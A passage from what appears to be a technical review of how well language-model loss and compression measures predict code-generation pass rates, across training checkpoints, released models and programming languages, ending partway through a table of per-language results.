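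Xing and colleagues left some complex HumanEval problems out of the loss calculation and don't report how many, so the loss covers an easier set of problems than the pass rate does. They acknowledge that even CodeLlama-34B can't be relied on to solve every problem, so some of its solutions to the remaining problems may be wrong.

The reference-solution loss also has an advantage over the other two losses because its validation problems come from the benchmarks, so it is computed on some of the same problems that determine the score. This is harmless for a team that only wants a substitute for its HumanEval score that takes less compute. But the coefficients don't show how well the loss on one set of problems predicts the pass rate on another.

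### Two trends that share a cause

Loss falls and pass rates rise during training, and any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate, whether or not one carries information about the other. If the loss fell at every one of the twenty checkpoints, it would rank them in chronological order. Its Spearman coefficient with the pass rate would then have the same magnitude as the coefficient for the number of tokens seen, which a developer knows without measuring anything.

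The paper doesn't report a coefficient for tokens seen, or whether a larger than usual drop in loss between two checkpoints went with a larger than usual gain in pass rate. Its p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰, don't establish such a link, because they assume twenty independent observations, and successive checkpoints of one model are not independent.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline from ten other training runs. Each run trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and saved 21 checkpoints, and the runs differed only in their random starting weights. The paper measured how consistently each score improved during training with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of checkpoint pairs in which the later checkpoint scored better minus the share in which it scored worse. The coefficient was 0.79 for HumanEval's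 pass rate, so the later checkpoint scored better in about 188 of the 210 pairs in a run. For the loss on HumanEval's correct answers, it was 0.98, or about 208 of 210 pairs.

In these runs, ranking the checkpoints by loss was nearly the same as ranking them by tokens seen. A Kendall coefficient of 0.79 usually corresponds to a Spearman coefficient a little above 0.9, so token count would have predicted the HumanEval ranking about as well as the losses did in the run by Xing and colleagues. The models were larger and trained on a general mixture of text, so the baseline may not carry over exactly, but it shows that token count alone can produce a high coefficient.

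A partial correlation removes the shared trend. With L for loss, P for pass rate and T for tokens seen, it is

r(L, P given T) = (r_LP − r_LT × r_PT) / √((1 − r_LT²)(1 − r_PT²))

For HumanEval in Python, the correlation between loss and pass rate (r_LP) is 0.958. If loss correlated with tokens seen at 0.98 and pass rate did so at 0.93, the partial correlation between loss and pass rate, controlling for tokens seen, would be 0.63, and loss would help predict pass rate beyond their shared trend. If pass rate instead correlated with tokens seen at 0.96, the partial correlation would be 0.3, and at 0.98 it would be slightly below zero. The published coefficient is compatible with all three cases.

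Training loss is the closest thing to a baseline in the paper, since it shares the trend but isn't specific to any task. The reference-solution loss has a higher coefficient than training loss on all seven tasks, by 0.04 on average, ranging from 0.01 on MBPP to 0.07 on CrossCodeEval. This suggests that the reference-solution loss adds information about the task, but the evidence is weak because all seven comparisons use the same twenty checkpoints, and because training loss comes from a different batch each time, which slightly changes its ranking of the checkpoints for reasons unrelated to skill.

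A cleaner test would compare models at the same token count, such as ten runs that differ only in their starting weights. If the runs with lower loss also had higher pass rates, the amount of training couldn't explain the difference, so loss would predict pass rate beyond what token count does. The test would need precise pass rates because such runs barely differ in loss.

### The weak result for held-out corpus loss

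The held-out corpus loss has by far the lowest coefficients in the table, and those for HumanEval in Python and BIRD-SQL aren't statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, this would mean the loss most developers monitor is a poor predictor of pass rate even within one run.

But training loss and held-out corpus loss should fall together here, because the model made a single pass over randomly drawn data, so every batch was new to it.

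The published coefficients show that they didn't. Correlations among three series constrain one another. If training loss correlates with the HumanEval Python score at 0.90 and held-out loss correlates with it at 0.40, the correlation between the two losses can be at most

0.90 × 0.40 + √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.40²)) = 0.76

If a loss falls in a straight line with random fluctuations around it, a correlation of 0.76 with time means that the fluctuations are about 85% as large as the spread caused by the fall, so the curve is very noisy for a validation loss.

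Xing and colleagues don't report the size of their held-out set. A small set probably wouldn't explain the raggedness by itself if it stayed the same throughout, because difficult files in it would raise the loss by a similar amount at every checkpoint. In the runs by Madaan and colleagues, the loss on HumanEval's 164 short solutions still put 99% of checkpoint pairs in order. The raggedness would be easier to understand if the held-out sample changed between checkpoints or came from an unrepresentative part of the corpus. Repeated copies of files in the training data could also have lowered the training loss through memorisation. The paper doesn't discuss the gap, so these explanations are guesses.

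Until somebody explains it, the second column is probably a better estimate than the third of how closely a well-measured held-out corpus loss would have tracked the scores in this run. The rank correlation would then be between about 0.7 and 0.9, and it would reflect the same shared trend.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Validation loss and pass rate can have a high rank correlation over a whole run even when loss predicts little better than chance which of two neighbouring checkpoints will score higher. With one sampled program per problem and a pass rate of 10%, the standard error on HumanEval is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 164), or 2.3 percentage points. If all problems are equally hard, the difference between two checkpoints' pass rates has a standard error of 3.3 points.

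Suppose a model's true pass rate climbs to 10% over twenty checkpoints, gaining half a point each time. Near the end of the run, the later of two neighbouring checkpoints scores higher only about 56% of the time, even though it is always better. For a half-point gain to equal two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 176 programs per problem at every checkpoint, close to the 200 that Chen and colleagues used.

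This noise also limits how closely any predictor can correlate with the measured pass rate. In the example, the twenty true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the sampling error averages about 1.7 points over the run, so even the true pass rate would correlate with the measured one at only about 0.86. Xing and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.96 for HumanEval in Python, which suggests that their scores were less noisy, relative to the overall improvement, than in this example.

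Real errors are somewhat smaller than the formula's estimates because problems differ in difficulty. A problem that both checkpoints always solve, or never solve, adds no noise to the difference between them. At the end of training, Madaan and colleagues' ten models had a mean pass rate of 11.9% on HumanEval. The formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points for that rate, but the observed standard deviation across the models was 1.75 points, even though it also includes any real differences in skill.

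Across these ten models, the pass rate varied by 15% of its mean, and the loss on the correct answers by 0.8% of its mean. But loss isn't always the steadier measure. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy followed the order of the checkpoints more closely than the loss on the correct answers did, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.74 compared with 0.30.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of fluctuation within single runs. For each of four OLMo 2 models (the generation before Olmo 3), they took the last 30 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, and divided the standard deviation of each score across those checkpoints by its mean.

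| OLMo 2 model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12.4% | 25.1% |
| 7B | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 13B | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| 32B | 3.7% | 4.7% |

For a model with a pass rate of 20%, a figure of 6% means a standard deviation of 1.2 points across checkpoints. The measure includes any real improvement over those steps, so it may slightly overstate the noise. At the smallest size, the noise on MBPP was larger than the gap between the best and worst of at least eight open models trained with similar compute.

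Heineman and colleagues also trained twenty models with a billion parameters each to find out whether such fluctuations are peculiar to one run. They varied the starting weights in ten models and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks that fluctuated a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between runs. A team with only one run can therefore use the scatter of its last few checkpoints to judge how large a difference must be to stand out from noise.

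Replacing the pass rate with the bits per byte (BPB) of the reference answers removes much of the noise. Heineman and colleagues compared one-billion-parameter models trained on 25 different corpora. They divided the spread of final scores across the corpora by the fluctuation between late checkpoints, after scaling both by the mean. With BPB instead of pass rate, this ratio rose from 6.1 to 25.1 on HumanEval and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. A less noisy measure is not necessarily more relevant; the number of tokens seen, for example, has no noise. But if loss and pass rate rank two neighbouring checkpoints differently, and the evaluator sampled only one program per problem, the disagreement is weak evidence against loss as a predictor.

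The average pass rate can also hide large changes on individual problems. In *CraftRTL* (2024), which trained a model on Verilog, a language for designing circuits, the training loss fell steadily. Yet between two checkpoints, the pass rate changed markedly on nearly 15% of the test problems, and as many got worse as got better. These changes continued late in training, even at a low learning rate. On the problems that got worse, the model was mostly on the right track but made small, seemingly trivial errors, as one would expect if a few tokens determine whether a program works. *CraftRTL* attributes the changes mainly to training solutions whose correctness couldn't be verified, so fewer problems may be affected with cleaner data.

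### What learning-rate decay does to both curves

Xing and colleagues used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which is common in recent pretraining runs. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls towards zero at the end. Most of their checkpoints come from the constant phase, so their coefficients provide little evidence about the decay phase, when both loss and scores can change faster than at any time since the start of training.

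*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) describes the loss with a formula of the form

L = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

where S₁ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, S₂ is a quantity that builds up as the learning rate falls, and the other letters are fitted constants. While the learning rate is constant, only the S₁ term lowers the loss, and it does so slowly. Once the decay begins, S₂ grows and has a much larger effect, so the loss drops sharply.

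A common explanation is that large steps keep the weights bouncing around a low-loss region without settling into it. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) gives some support for this. In its experiments, the loss fell smoothly all the way along a straight line from the weights before the decay to the weights after it.

A flat loss curve during the constant learning-rate phase is weak evidence that a model has stopped learning. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), the report on a small model designed to run on ordinary processors, reports that the loss changed very little between about step 20,000 and step 68,461. An observer took this for a stall, but nearly all the remaining improvement came during the learning-rate decay.

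Benchmark scores also jump when the learning rate decays. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes three copies split off from the main training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, each with its learning rate decayed. The decays ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and in each copy scores rose rapidly soon after the decay began. Because the jumps came at three quite different points in training, they are hard to attribute to the number of tokens seen. In a later phase of training, scores rose sharply again when decay began after about 10 trillion tokens, with the largest gains on GSM8K and a set of reasoning tasks.

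If a given loss corresponds to the same pass rate before and after the learning rate decays, a team could fit a curve to checkpoints from the constant phase and use it to forecast the final pass rate from the final loss. Otherwise, the forecast will be off for the final model.

Comparisons of learning-rate schedules offer indirect evidence. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), which recommends decaying the learning rate to zero, differences between models on downstream tasks largely matched the differences in training and validation loss. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports an exception in which decaying to zero instead of to 10% of the peak rate lowered the loss but also lowered the aggregate benchmark score, from 46.26 to 45.88. The paper suggests that the model saturated too early, though the 0.38-point gap could also be noise. Neither study was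 designed to test whether generated programs run.

Developers often change the training data when they start to decay the learning rate, which makes the effect of the decay hard to isolate. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained in four stages, with a constant learning rate for the first 10 trillion tokens and a decay over the last trillion. The first stage contained no mathematics data because the team's mathematics datasets were small. Scores after each stage therefore reflect both the learning rate schedule and the changing data mixture.

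*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2024) tested the contribution of the data separately. The decay phase for its open code models used 100 billion tokens. About 84% of this data was the same kind of code as before, 12% was algorithmic code selected with keywords such as "leetcode", and the remaining 4% or so was synthetic. The synthetic part included self-contained functions that had passed their own tests, much like the problems in HumanEval and MBPP. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the algorithmic and synthetic data in this phase scored considerably lower. Some of the improvement during OpenCoder's decay phase therefore came from training on code that resembles the benchmarks.

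Training losses from before and after a change of data also aren't directly comparable, because the batches contain different text. In a second experiment, Huang, Cheng and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on their full data and another only on code from GitHub repositories with at least five stars. The second model had lower training loss but worse benchmark scores. The researchers suggest that the filtered code was less diverse, which would make it easier to predict. Measuring loss on a fixed held-out set avoids this problem, but if the set consists of ordinary repository code, the loss may not reflect much of what the model learns from the new data.

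A decay can even create a correlation where there was none. Suppose loss and pass rate are unrelated over eighteen checkpoints from the constant phase, then both improve by five standard deviations for two checkpoints after the decay. Pearson's coefficient over all twenty is about 0.69, even though loss was no help in choosing among the first eighteen. Spearman's coefficient, which does not depend on the size of the jump, is about 0.27.

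Researchers could test this directly using the intermediate checkpoints of OpenCoder that Huang, Cheng and colleagues released. They could measure held-out corpus loss, reference-solution loss and pass rates before and after the learning rate decay. Huang, Cheng and colleagues report that StarCoder2-15B, another open code model with public training data, came without such checkpoints. The most informative test would copy the LLM-jp-4 design and decay the learning rate from several points without changing the data. Researchers could then look for a decayed early checkpoint and an undecayed later one with the same loss, and compare their pass rates.

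Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup because checkpoints from different points of a decay aren't comparable. They trained small models for 40 passes over about 38,000 Python examples. In the largest, a conventional transformer with 47 million parameters, the loss on held-out answers rose from 1.15 after 20 passes to 1.45 after 40. On a scale from 0 to 10, another language model rated the generated code 3.12 after 20 passes and 3.01 after 40. The dataset has no unit tests, so the ratings can't establish whether the programs worked. They indicate that the quality of a model's own output can change far less than its loss on text written by others.

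## Loss and coding scores compared across released models

Published base models differ in size, training data and tokenizer all at once. In the twenty-checkpoint run, the amount of training could explain both the fall in loss and the rise in pass rates. Across published models, it is not the obvious common cause of low loss and high pass rates, but several other differences could explain both.

### A nearly straight line across 28 models

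Later work on this question builds on that of Huang and colleagues, who compared 28 base models on coding. The models had 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, and nine were specialised in code. Huang and colleagues measured each model's bits per character (BPC) on their GitHub corpus from mid-2023, using a 1,900-token context for every model. They calculated pass rates from one program per problem, generated by greedy decoding.

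| Benchmark | Pearson coefficient | Error of the straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.903 | 5.0 points |
| MBPP | 0.916 | 5.5 points |
| DS-1000 | 0.946 | 3.2 points |
| Average of the three | 0.937 | 4.0 points |

The error is the root mean square, roughly how far a typical model lies from the line.

Huang and colleagues attribute the high coefficient for DS-1000 to their choice of text. The popular Python repositories in their corpus mostly concern data science and machine learning, as do the DS-1000 problems. With 28 models, the gap between 0.946 and 0.903 could also be chance. Two of their other experiments give better evidence that the text should match the task. BPC on GitHub code correlated much less with general-knowledge test scores than BPC on web text did. When models solved grade-school math problems by writing programs, BPC on a mixture of Python and mathematics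 papers tracked their scores better than BPC on either alone.

Along the fitted line, each 0.01 decrease in BPC corresponds to an increase of about 2.4 points in average pass rate. This trend can't continue far beyond the models in the study, the best of which had a BPC of 0.225 and an average pass rate of 52%. To average 90%, a model would need a BPC of about 0.05, and real code, with its comments and arbitrary names, is unlikely to be that predictable. Huang and colleagues also restricted their conclusion to well-trained models because weak models' scores are too noisy, so the line is a poor guide to early pretraining checkpoints.

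### Newer code models

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, plotted the average score of several newer code models against BPC in the same way and found no clear relation. They attributed this to the use of only three Python benchmarks, inconsistencies in the scores that developers report for their own models, and instruction data in some pretraining corpora. A simpler reason is that code models resemble one another more than models in a mixed group do. In Huang and colleagues' published table, the coefficient drops from 0.94 for all 28 models to 0.74 for the nine code models.

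Xuyang and colleagues then redid the comparison with a different way of measuring BPC, a new corpus and a broader benchmark. They also fine-tuned every model briefly before testing it.

The change to BPC applies to files longer than a model's context window, the number of tokens it can read at once. If an evaluator cuts such a file into separate pieces, the first tokens of each piece lose their context and their loss rises. Xuyang and colleagues instead move the window forward by a quarter of its length at a time. They count the loss on every token in the first window, then only on the last quarter of each later window. Each of those later tokens has at least three quarters of a window before it, and seven eighths on average. Because the windows overlap, the model has to process most tokens four times.

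Huang and colleagues had also used a sliding window, but they kept it the same size for all models. Here the window size differs by model, which favours models with long windows. The effect on the public corpus was probably small, because its entries average about 4,400 characters and text of that length fits in most of these models' windows.

That corpus contains 17 million characters from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, a period chosen to fall after the models' training data. About 41% of it is Python, and the rest is mostly Java, JavaScript, Go and R. New repositories often contain old code, so the team also removed near-duplicates. They filtered files with fixed rules rather than a language model, which might have kept more of the text that other models in its family predict well. A second corpus came from private code.

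The benchmark, OmniCodeBench, combines nine existing ones, including HumanEval and MBPP, in four categories: writing code, repairing it, explaining it and reasoning about what it does. Each category has equal weight, so writing programs from a description accounts for only a quarter of the score. The models produced ten answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.2. The combined score followed BPC more closely than scores on individual task types, and the fit was worse for SQL than for Python.

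### Format annealing

Before running a program, the evaluator has to extract it from the model's output. A base model may format its answer in a way the extraction script can't handle, or write a placeholder such as `pass` instead of a solution, as in many files on GitHub. Either failure lowers the pass rate but hardly affects the model's loss on ordinary code.

Xuyang and colleagues address this with format annealing, a short fine-tune that teaches a model the expected answer format. The 4,995 training examples come from code commits, documented functions and LeetCode programming exercises, all rewritten in the benchmarks' format. They chose material that the models had probably seen in pretraining, so that the fine-tune would add little knowledge. Training lasted at most four passes, or about 160 steps, and ended early once no more than 1% of a model's answers on MBPP+, a stricter version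 of MBPP, were empty after extraction.

StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on MBPP+ before the fine-tune and one after it, while CodeGemma-2B gave 55 before and two after. The other three models with published counts gave only 10 to 13 before it. Without some correction, a ranking by pass rate would therefore partly reflect which models produce output that the script can read.

However, the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' answer format. Its LeetCode solutions and bug fixes also gave the models practice at the tasks themselves, and models that were slower to learn the format got more of it. The rule for stopping training also used MBPP+, although MBPP is part of the final benchmark. This is probably a minor problem, because the rule counts empty answers, not correct ones.

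Xuyang and colleagues report that format annealing moved weak models such as CodeLlama-7B up towards the fitted curve and some strong models down towards it. They interpret the downward moves as a sign that annealing removed an advantage from contamination or instruction data. But a short fine-tune could also have made a good model slightly worse. And a score closer to the curve is fairer only if the curve is right, which is what the study was meant to test.

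### Linear, exponential or sigmoid

After these changes, BPC on the public corpus had a Pearson correlation of 0.956 with the logarithm of the combined score C. The fitted relation is

log C = a − b × BPC

where a and b are constants. Xuyang and colleagues call this relation logarithmic, but the score itself grows exponentially as BPC falls, because each equal drop in BPC multiplies C by the same factor. An exponential has no ceiling, so the curve eventually passes 100%.

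For a single problem with a single correct program, an exponential is what theory predicts, since the probability of writing that program is e^(−S), with S its summed loss. A benchmark contains many problems, though, and each can add at most one success to the total. As the easy problems approach certainty, the average has to level off. A sigmoid has this property:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × BPC)))

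A sigmoid is almost exponential at low scores and almost straight around 50%. Scores from weak models could therefore fit an exponential, and scores from middling models could fit a straight line, even if both groups lay on the same sigmoid. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a shifted and scaled sigmoid to relate accuracy on each benchmark to bits per byte (BPB), following Meta's method for its Llama 3 models.

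The table below compares the three forms using the scores Huang and colleagues published for the 28 models. The correlation is between BPC and the average score C, its logarithm or its log-odds, ln(C / (1 − C)). Errors are in percentage points, after converting each prediction back to a pass rate.

| Form | Correlation | Error | Prediction at BPC 0.20 | Prediction at BPC 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
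| Linear | 0.937 | 4.0 | 54% | 66% |
| Exponential | 0.940 | 4.9 | 69% | 111% |
| Sigmoid | 0.945 | 4.3 | 59% | 73% |

The three forms fit almost equally well within the range of the data. The exponential has a slightly higher correlation than the straight line but larger errors, partly because its fit minimises errors in the logarithm of the score rather than in points. The forms differ clearly only below a BPC of 0.225, where there are no models to test them. A developer forecasting the score of a better model than any in the study would therefore get very different answers depending on the form used.

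Xuyang and colleagues chose an exponential fit, which models the logarithm of the score, because its error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. These errors are on different scales. The straight line's error is 11.5 percentage points, while the exponential's is measured in the logarithm of the score, so its size in points depends on the score. For a model at 40%, it is about 2.3 points if the logarithm is natural and 5.6 points if it is base 10. The exponential probably did fit their models better, but not necessarily by the factor of two that the raw numbers suggest. They also chose it after comparing both fits on the same models, so new models would provide a fairer test.

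The results for the two corpora are also hard to reconcile. Xuyang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.956 for both, with an error of about 6% on the public corpus and 9% on the private one. In a straight-line fit, the error is the standard deviation of the log scores multiplied by √(1 − r²). The scores don't depend on which corpus supplied the BPC, so equal coefficients imply equal errors. Unless the two fits used different models, at least one of these figures must be wrong.

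Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang and colleagues saw a straight line because they looked at a limited part of the curve. But the average scores in Huang's study run from 8.5% to 52%, and the straight line still has the smallest errors over that range. Xuyang and colleagues also write that the fit isn't yet accurate enough to calculate a benchmark score from BPC.

### What else differs between the models

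Model size is the first alternative explanation, as it was for the Codex results. In all nine model families with more than one member in the data from Huang and colleagues, the larger models have lower BPC and higher average scores. Across families, however, the logarithm of the parameter count has a correlation of only about 0.33 with the average score, compared with 0.94 for BPC. For example, CodeLlama-7B has a lower BPC than the general-purpose Llama-2-70B and a higher average score (32.7% against 30.4%).

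BPC therefore reflects something that size does not, most likely how much good code a model trained on. Training on good code lowers the loss on code and teaches the model to write programs. This makes BPC useful for ranking finished models, but a developer can't conclude that every change that lowers the loss will raise the pass rate.

A model's input format can also affect how much data it is trained on. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) trained code models on equal numbers of symbols, either bytes or tokens, to keep the computation comparable. A token usually covers several bytes, so the models trained on tokens processed more code.

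The relation between loss and accuracy can depend on the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* had to fit a separate sigmoid for each dataset, because the relation varied significantly with where the data came from, how it was selected and how strictly it was filtered. In its plots for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, models with the same BPB could differ in accuracy. Those plots measure question answering rather than programming, but different code models also train on differently filtered data.

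Training on benchmark solutions, instruction data or benchmark-like functions of the kind OpenCoder's developers added can raise coding scores without much effect on the loss on ordinary repositories. In the study by Huang and colleagues, all three DeepSeek-Coder models score 4 to 8 points above the fitted line. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on private data resembling HumanEval and MBPP, but had no reliable way to check.

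The models were tested for direct exposure to the benchmarks with Min-K% Prob, which averages the negative log-probabilities of the 20% of tokens in a benchmark text to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. An unusually low average suggests that the text was in the model's training data. The test flagged Qwen models on two mathematics benchmarks and no models on the coding benchmarks. However, it is designed to detect text that appeared in training, so it could miss training on new exercises of the same kind.

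A model's distance from the line is not enough to identify contamination, because differences in training data, architecture or output format could also produce gaps of about 8 points. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter general-purpose model is furthest above the line, with an average about 8 points higher than its BPC predicts. Jamba, which is only partly a transformer, is about 8 points below the line. Huang and colleagues describe Jamba as fitting the line well, although its error is twice the typical error.

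These gaps matter most when two models have similar losses. Seven of the 28 models have a BPC between 0.244 and 0.268. The line predicts that their average scores will differ by at most about 6 points, but they range from 32.7% to 46.6%. Within this group the correlation is −0.13, so lower loss went, if anything, with slightly lower scores.

The typical error of 4 points gives a rough idea of how often BPC would rank two models correctly. If models scatter around the line independently, the model with the lower BPC has about a 66% chance of having the higher average score when the difference in BPC is 0.01, and about a 90% chance when it is 0.03. Measuring BPC on more text would hardly improve these odds, because a given model's BPC varied by only about 0.002 when Huang and colleagues measured it on three different samples of web text.

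### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 base models compress text published in July 2026, including 500 samples of Python code. It compared the results with accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU, not with coding pass rates. Models that compressed scientific papers and code better tended to have higher MMLU accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

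Differences in scale probably explain much of that coefficient. The models have between 0.1 and 36 billion parameters, and size alone accounts for 83% of the variation in how well they compress Python. The correlation between compression and MMLU was also nearly the same, between 0.85 and 0.88, whether the text was Python, C++ or physics papers. When compression of such different texts predicts a score about equally well, the correlation can't show that any one of them is especially related to that score.

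These compression rates can be compared with results on executed code by using the benchmark scores in *Olmo 3*, which tested many base models with one set of evaluation tools. Eleven models have both compression rates and benchmark scores. The table converts the compression rates to BPB and lists the best compressor first.

| Model | BPB on Python | HumanEval | MBPP | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
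| Seed-OSS 36B | 0.342 | 71.3% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.358 | 65.6% | 69.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.369 | 62.1% | 60.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.379 | 71.7% | 66.2% | 33.1% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.393 | 65.8% | 59.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.397 | 66.1% | 55.4% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.406 | 40.4% | 12.1% | 22.2% |
| Marin 32B | 0.409 | 52.3% | 52.1% | 26.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 0.434 | 21.6% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
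| Marin 8B | 0.437 | 31.6% | 36.5% | 16.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.440 | 49.1% | 43.6% | 20.2% |

The Pearson coefficients are 0.94 for DS-1000, 0.80 for HumanEval and 0.73 for MBPP. This is a small, informal replication, but the text is newer than all eleven models, so they can hardly have memorised it. The relation found in 2024 still roughly holds for models that write much better code.

The low coefficient for MBPP is due to one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12.1% on MBPP but 40.4% on HumanEval. Without it, the coefficient rises to 0.95. The most likely cause is incorrectly formatted output, and in a sample of eleven, one such failure can hide a strong relation. The scores *Olmo 3* reports for Granite 3.3 8B are an even clearer example, at 48.5% on MBPP and zero on HumanEval.

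HumanEval fits less well for a different reason. Qwen3 8B has the highest score of the eleven, ahead of three models with lower loss and at least three times as many parameters. At the bottom of the table, Apertus 8B, Marin 8B and Olmo 3 7B differ by only 0.006 BPB, and among them higher loss goes with higher scores on all three benchmarks. Olmo 3 7B has the highest loss of the three but scores more than twice as high as Apertus 8B on HumanEval. Late in pretraining, its developers added a 100-billion-token stage that included many coding and math problems and examples of following instructions. This data should help with HumanEval more than with predicting ordinary Python files, though the scores alone can't prove that it caused the difference.

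*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) cites the near-linear result in support of likelihood-based tests of base models, but it uses these tests to predict how well coding agents will perform after further training.

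## Differences between programming languages and kinds of task

Most of the evidence so far comes from Python, but developers train code models on many languages and use them for more than writing short functions. Developers can measure validation loss separately for each language. The evidence that a model's programs in a given language improve as its loss on that language falls is much stronger than the evidence that a model writes better programs in the languages where its loss is lower.

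### An early comparison across languages

To compare languages on executed code, an evaluator needs the same problems in each language. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages. It uses a small compiler for each language to convert the function signature, the tests, the type annotations and the Python-specific terms in the problem description. The compiler doesn't convert the function body, because the model has to write it.

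The HumanEval pass@1 of code-davinci-002, a Codex model, did not correlate strongly with the Codex perplexities that Xu and colleagues had published for 11 of the languages tested. Pass@1 was measured with 200 samples per problem. JavaScript and TypeScript had the highest perplexities, yet Codex did best on them. Its pass@1 was about 48% on JavaScript and 45.9% on Python, though this difference was not statistically significant.

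The perplexities and the pass rates came from different models, as Cassano and colleagues suspected. Xu and colleagues name an older engine, code-davinci-001. Codex's training data may also have included Xu and colleagues' test files, which would lower its perplexity on them without helping it solve the translated problems.

The table shows their perplexities for Codex and for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The middle column converts the Codex figures into the average loss on a whole file.

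| Language | Codex perplexity | Codex loss per file (nats) | GPT-NeoX perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 2.40 | 489 | 3.41 |
| JavaScript | 2.17 | 423 | 2.62 |
| PHP | 1.98 | 312 | 2.45 |
| Rust | 1.96 | 725 | 2.92 |
| C++ | 1.95 | 465 | 2.32 |
| Java | 1.94 | 434 | 2.47 |
| Scala | 1.75 | 368 | 3.33 |
| C# | 1.72 | 365 | 2.12 |
| Python | 1.47 | 307 | 2.61 |
| Go | 1.39 | 263 | 1.85 |
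| Ruby | 1.39 | 153 | 2.89 |

Ruby is tied for the lowest perplexity under Codex but has the fourth highest under GPT-NeoX, as one would expect if Codex had been trained on some of the Ruby files. JavaScript, which had the best pass rate, has the second highest perplexity under Codex but only the fifth highest under GPT-NeoX. The surprising finding that the language with nearly the worst perplexity had the best pass rate may therefore hold only for Codex's perplexities.

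The pass rates also varied little, with nine of the 11 between 40% and about 48%. Prompt changes could move scores by a similar amount. Switching to multi-line comments raised pass@1 by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 points in PHP, and removing the lines that name a function's arguments lowered it by 8 points in Perl. Neither change would affect the loss on ordinary source files. The result is weak evidence on its own, but there are good reasons to expect such comparisons to fail even with better measurements.

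### Verbosity and unavoidable unpredictability

The unit of measurement is one reason. Xu and colleagues divided each model's total loss by the number of tokens that a syntax-highlighting tool finds in the code. That count is the same for every model, so models can be compared within a language, but losses in different languages aren't comparable because the amount a token accomplishes varies by language. When loss is measured per file instead, Rust has by far the highest Codex loss, and JavaScript is again only fifth. Loss per file isn't a fair basis for comparing languages either, since the files in each language do different things.

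Suppose the same function takes 40 tokens in Python and 80 in Java, and the model predicts most of the extra Java tokens, such as braces and type declarations, almost perfectly. If the summed loss is 12 nats in Python and 14 in Java, the loss per token is lower in Java (0.175) than in Python (0.30). Yet the model is about seven times as likely to write the Python reference solution as the Java one.

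Languages also differ in how predictable their code can ever be. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 models, each on one of seven languages, with 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and 2 to 64 billion tokens. For each language they fitted

L(N, D) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L_∞

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and N_c, D_c and the exponents are fitted constants. L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model and the dataset become. It was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Python also had the largest exponents, so its loss gained most from bigger models and more data.

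Yang and colleagues attribute the low irreducible loss for C# to strict types and consistent naming conventions, and the high one for Python to its many idioms and coding styles. A high irreducible loss can therefore mean that programmers have many acceptable ways to write the same thing, which makes the next token harder to guess without making a working program harder to write. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime*, found a lower intrinsic loss for code than for natural language and point to strict syntax, standard templates and common idioms. For the same reason, this lower loss doesn't mean that models write better programs than prose.

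Yang and colleagues also ran programs generated by larger models, which they had trained on all seven languages at once. They trained one set of models on shuffled files and another on documents that pair a program with its translation. The table shows pass@1 on MultiPL-E for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Language | Rank by irreducible loss (1 = lowest) | Shuffled files | Paired translations |
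|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 1 | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Java | 2 | 14.6% | 32.3% |
| TypeScript | 3 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| JavaScript | 4 | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| Python | 5 | 34.2% | 26.2% |

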